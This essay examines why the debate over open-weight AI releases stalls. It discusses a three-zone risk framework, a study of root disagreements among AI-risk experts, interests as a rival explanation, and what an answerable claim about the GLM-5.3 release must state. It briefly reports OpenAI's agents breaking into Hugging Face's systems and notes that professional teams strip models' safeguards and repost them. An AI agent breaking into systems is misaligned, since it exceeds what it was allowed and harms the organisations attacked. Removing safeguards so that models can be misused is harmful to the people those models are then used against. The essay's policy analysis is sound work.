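Expert meetings have produced some agreement on policy. According to Tse and colleagues, the Singapore Consensus, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and a United Nations scientific panel all call for urgent work on the risks of open weights without undermining the benefits of openness. This agreement is useful, but it is general enough for both the July signatories and Amodei to accept.

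Tse and colleagues offer a more specific framework, which drew on workshops in Paris and Shanghai. They acknowledge that there is no agreed definition of AI openness, and they limit their scope to models at or near the frontier. They ask assessors to consider together where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it can do after fine-tuning, and how well society can withstand the harm. The possible misusers range from ordinary users with published tricks to organisations with resources like the developer's. One group can help another, as when a professional team removes a model's safeguards and posts a version that anyone can run.

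The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one. The zones provide a common vocabulary, but two assessors could still place the same model in different zones if they disagreed about society's defences. An open-weight developer and a safety organisation wrote the framework together, a small example of groups with different concerns agreeing on terms. No American developer of closed models co-wrote it.

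It is less clear that common definitions would reduce disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) provide indirect evidence from debates about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast. They used language models to break each guest's argument into its premises, then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning first diverged. On whether AI threatens human survival, about 40% of these root disagreements were about cause and effect, 26% about forecasts, 19% about present facts and 11% about values, leaving about 4% for definitions.

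The study was not about open weights and did not test what happens when people agree on definitions first. Guests also left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, so the language models had to infer them. But the result fits an earlier project that Koçak and colleagues describe, in which opposing experts worked together for months and still hardly converged. Definitions may matter more in the open-weight dispute, where one of the loudest arguments was about the word "ban", but clearer terms would probably not resolve most of the disagreement.

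### Interests as a rival explanation

Artzi, writing the day after Amodei's statement, instead blamed the poor quality of the debate on all sides letting their own interests take it over. In Artzi's view, they at times seem to keep it shallow on purpose because the complications don't suit them. Closed developers have high valuations to protect, Nvidia wants many customers, and academics (including Artzi) need open models for their research. Artzi also saw self-interest in how Hugging Face responded after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. It asked OpenAI for what looked to Artzi like a $100 million gift to Hugging Face's own platform.

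Artzi thinks this leaves two important questions neglected: who will pay to train open models, and how far China's industrial policy supports them. The second is hard to judge from outside because private companies and the state are so closely connected in China. Clearer definitions of "open" or "safe" would not answer either question.

There is some evidence for this explanation. According to Masnick, OpenAI and Google signed the letter only after people noticed their absence, which looks more like concern for reputation than a change of mind about what "open" means. Marcus accuses Mark Zuckerberg of praising open source and then releasing only a model's weights, despite knowing the difference. But Marcus also criticises the *New York Times* for calling the same model open source. The newspaper does not sell AI models, so its mistake was probably just confusion.

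It is too easy to explain positions by interests. Artzi counts OpenAI as an opponent of open models because they threaten its valuation, yet OpenAI signed the letter, which Forlini attributes to a different interest, avoiding government interference. If a company's interests can explain either choice, they don't predict much. Artzi also discloses a job at Google DeepMind and deliberately leaves Google out of the discussion.

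People at the same company can also want different things. Willison reports that on 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was among them, although slower development could cost OpenAI money. The two letters are compatible, but OpenAI's commercial interest does not obviously explain both.

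Confusion and self-interest probably work together. The broad sense of "ban" suits Anthropic's critics and the narrow sense suits Anthropic, so neither has much reason to settle on a meaning. But these explanations don't account for the whole dispute. Nobody has good data on whether attackers or defenders gain more from open weights, and that would still be true if every participant were disinterested and used the same definitions. The sides also disagree about values. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which reviews research on AI safety and AI ethics, describes the central disagreement over openness as one about how much centralised control over AI is justified.

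### What an answerable claim needs

The claim "Publishing GLM-5.3 was dangerous" is hard to debate because it could mean many things. The table shows what a critic would need to add to it.

| What to state | Example for GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|
| What the developer released, and when | The weights, on 28 August 2026 |
| The harm | Break-ins at companies |
| The attacker | A criminal group that can rent enough hardware to run the model |
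| The baseline | Kimi K3, the best open model until then |
| The state of the safeguards | Refusals removed from both models |
| The evidence | 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 32% for Kimi K3, from different testers |
| The prediction | More successful break-ins within a year than if Zhipu had withheld the weights |
| The benefit, with its own baseline | Flaws that defenders fix with GLM-5.3 and could not have fixed with GLM-5.2 |
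| The proposed rule | A six-month delay for any open model that scores above 50% |

The prediction and the proposed rule are invented, but the dates and scores are real. A supporter of the release could now reply that taking over a browser in a test is much easier than breaking into a well-defended company, or that a rival would have published an equally capable model by winter. The critic could answer both points with evidence.
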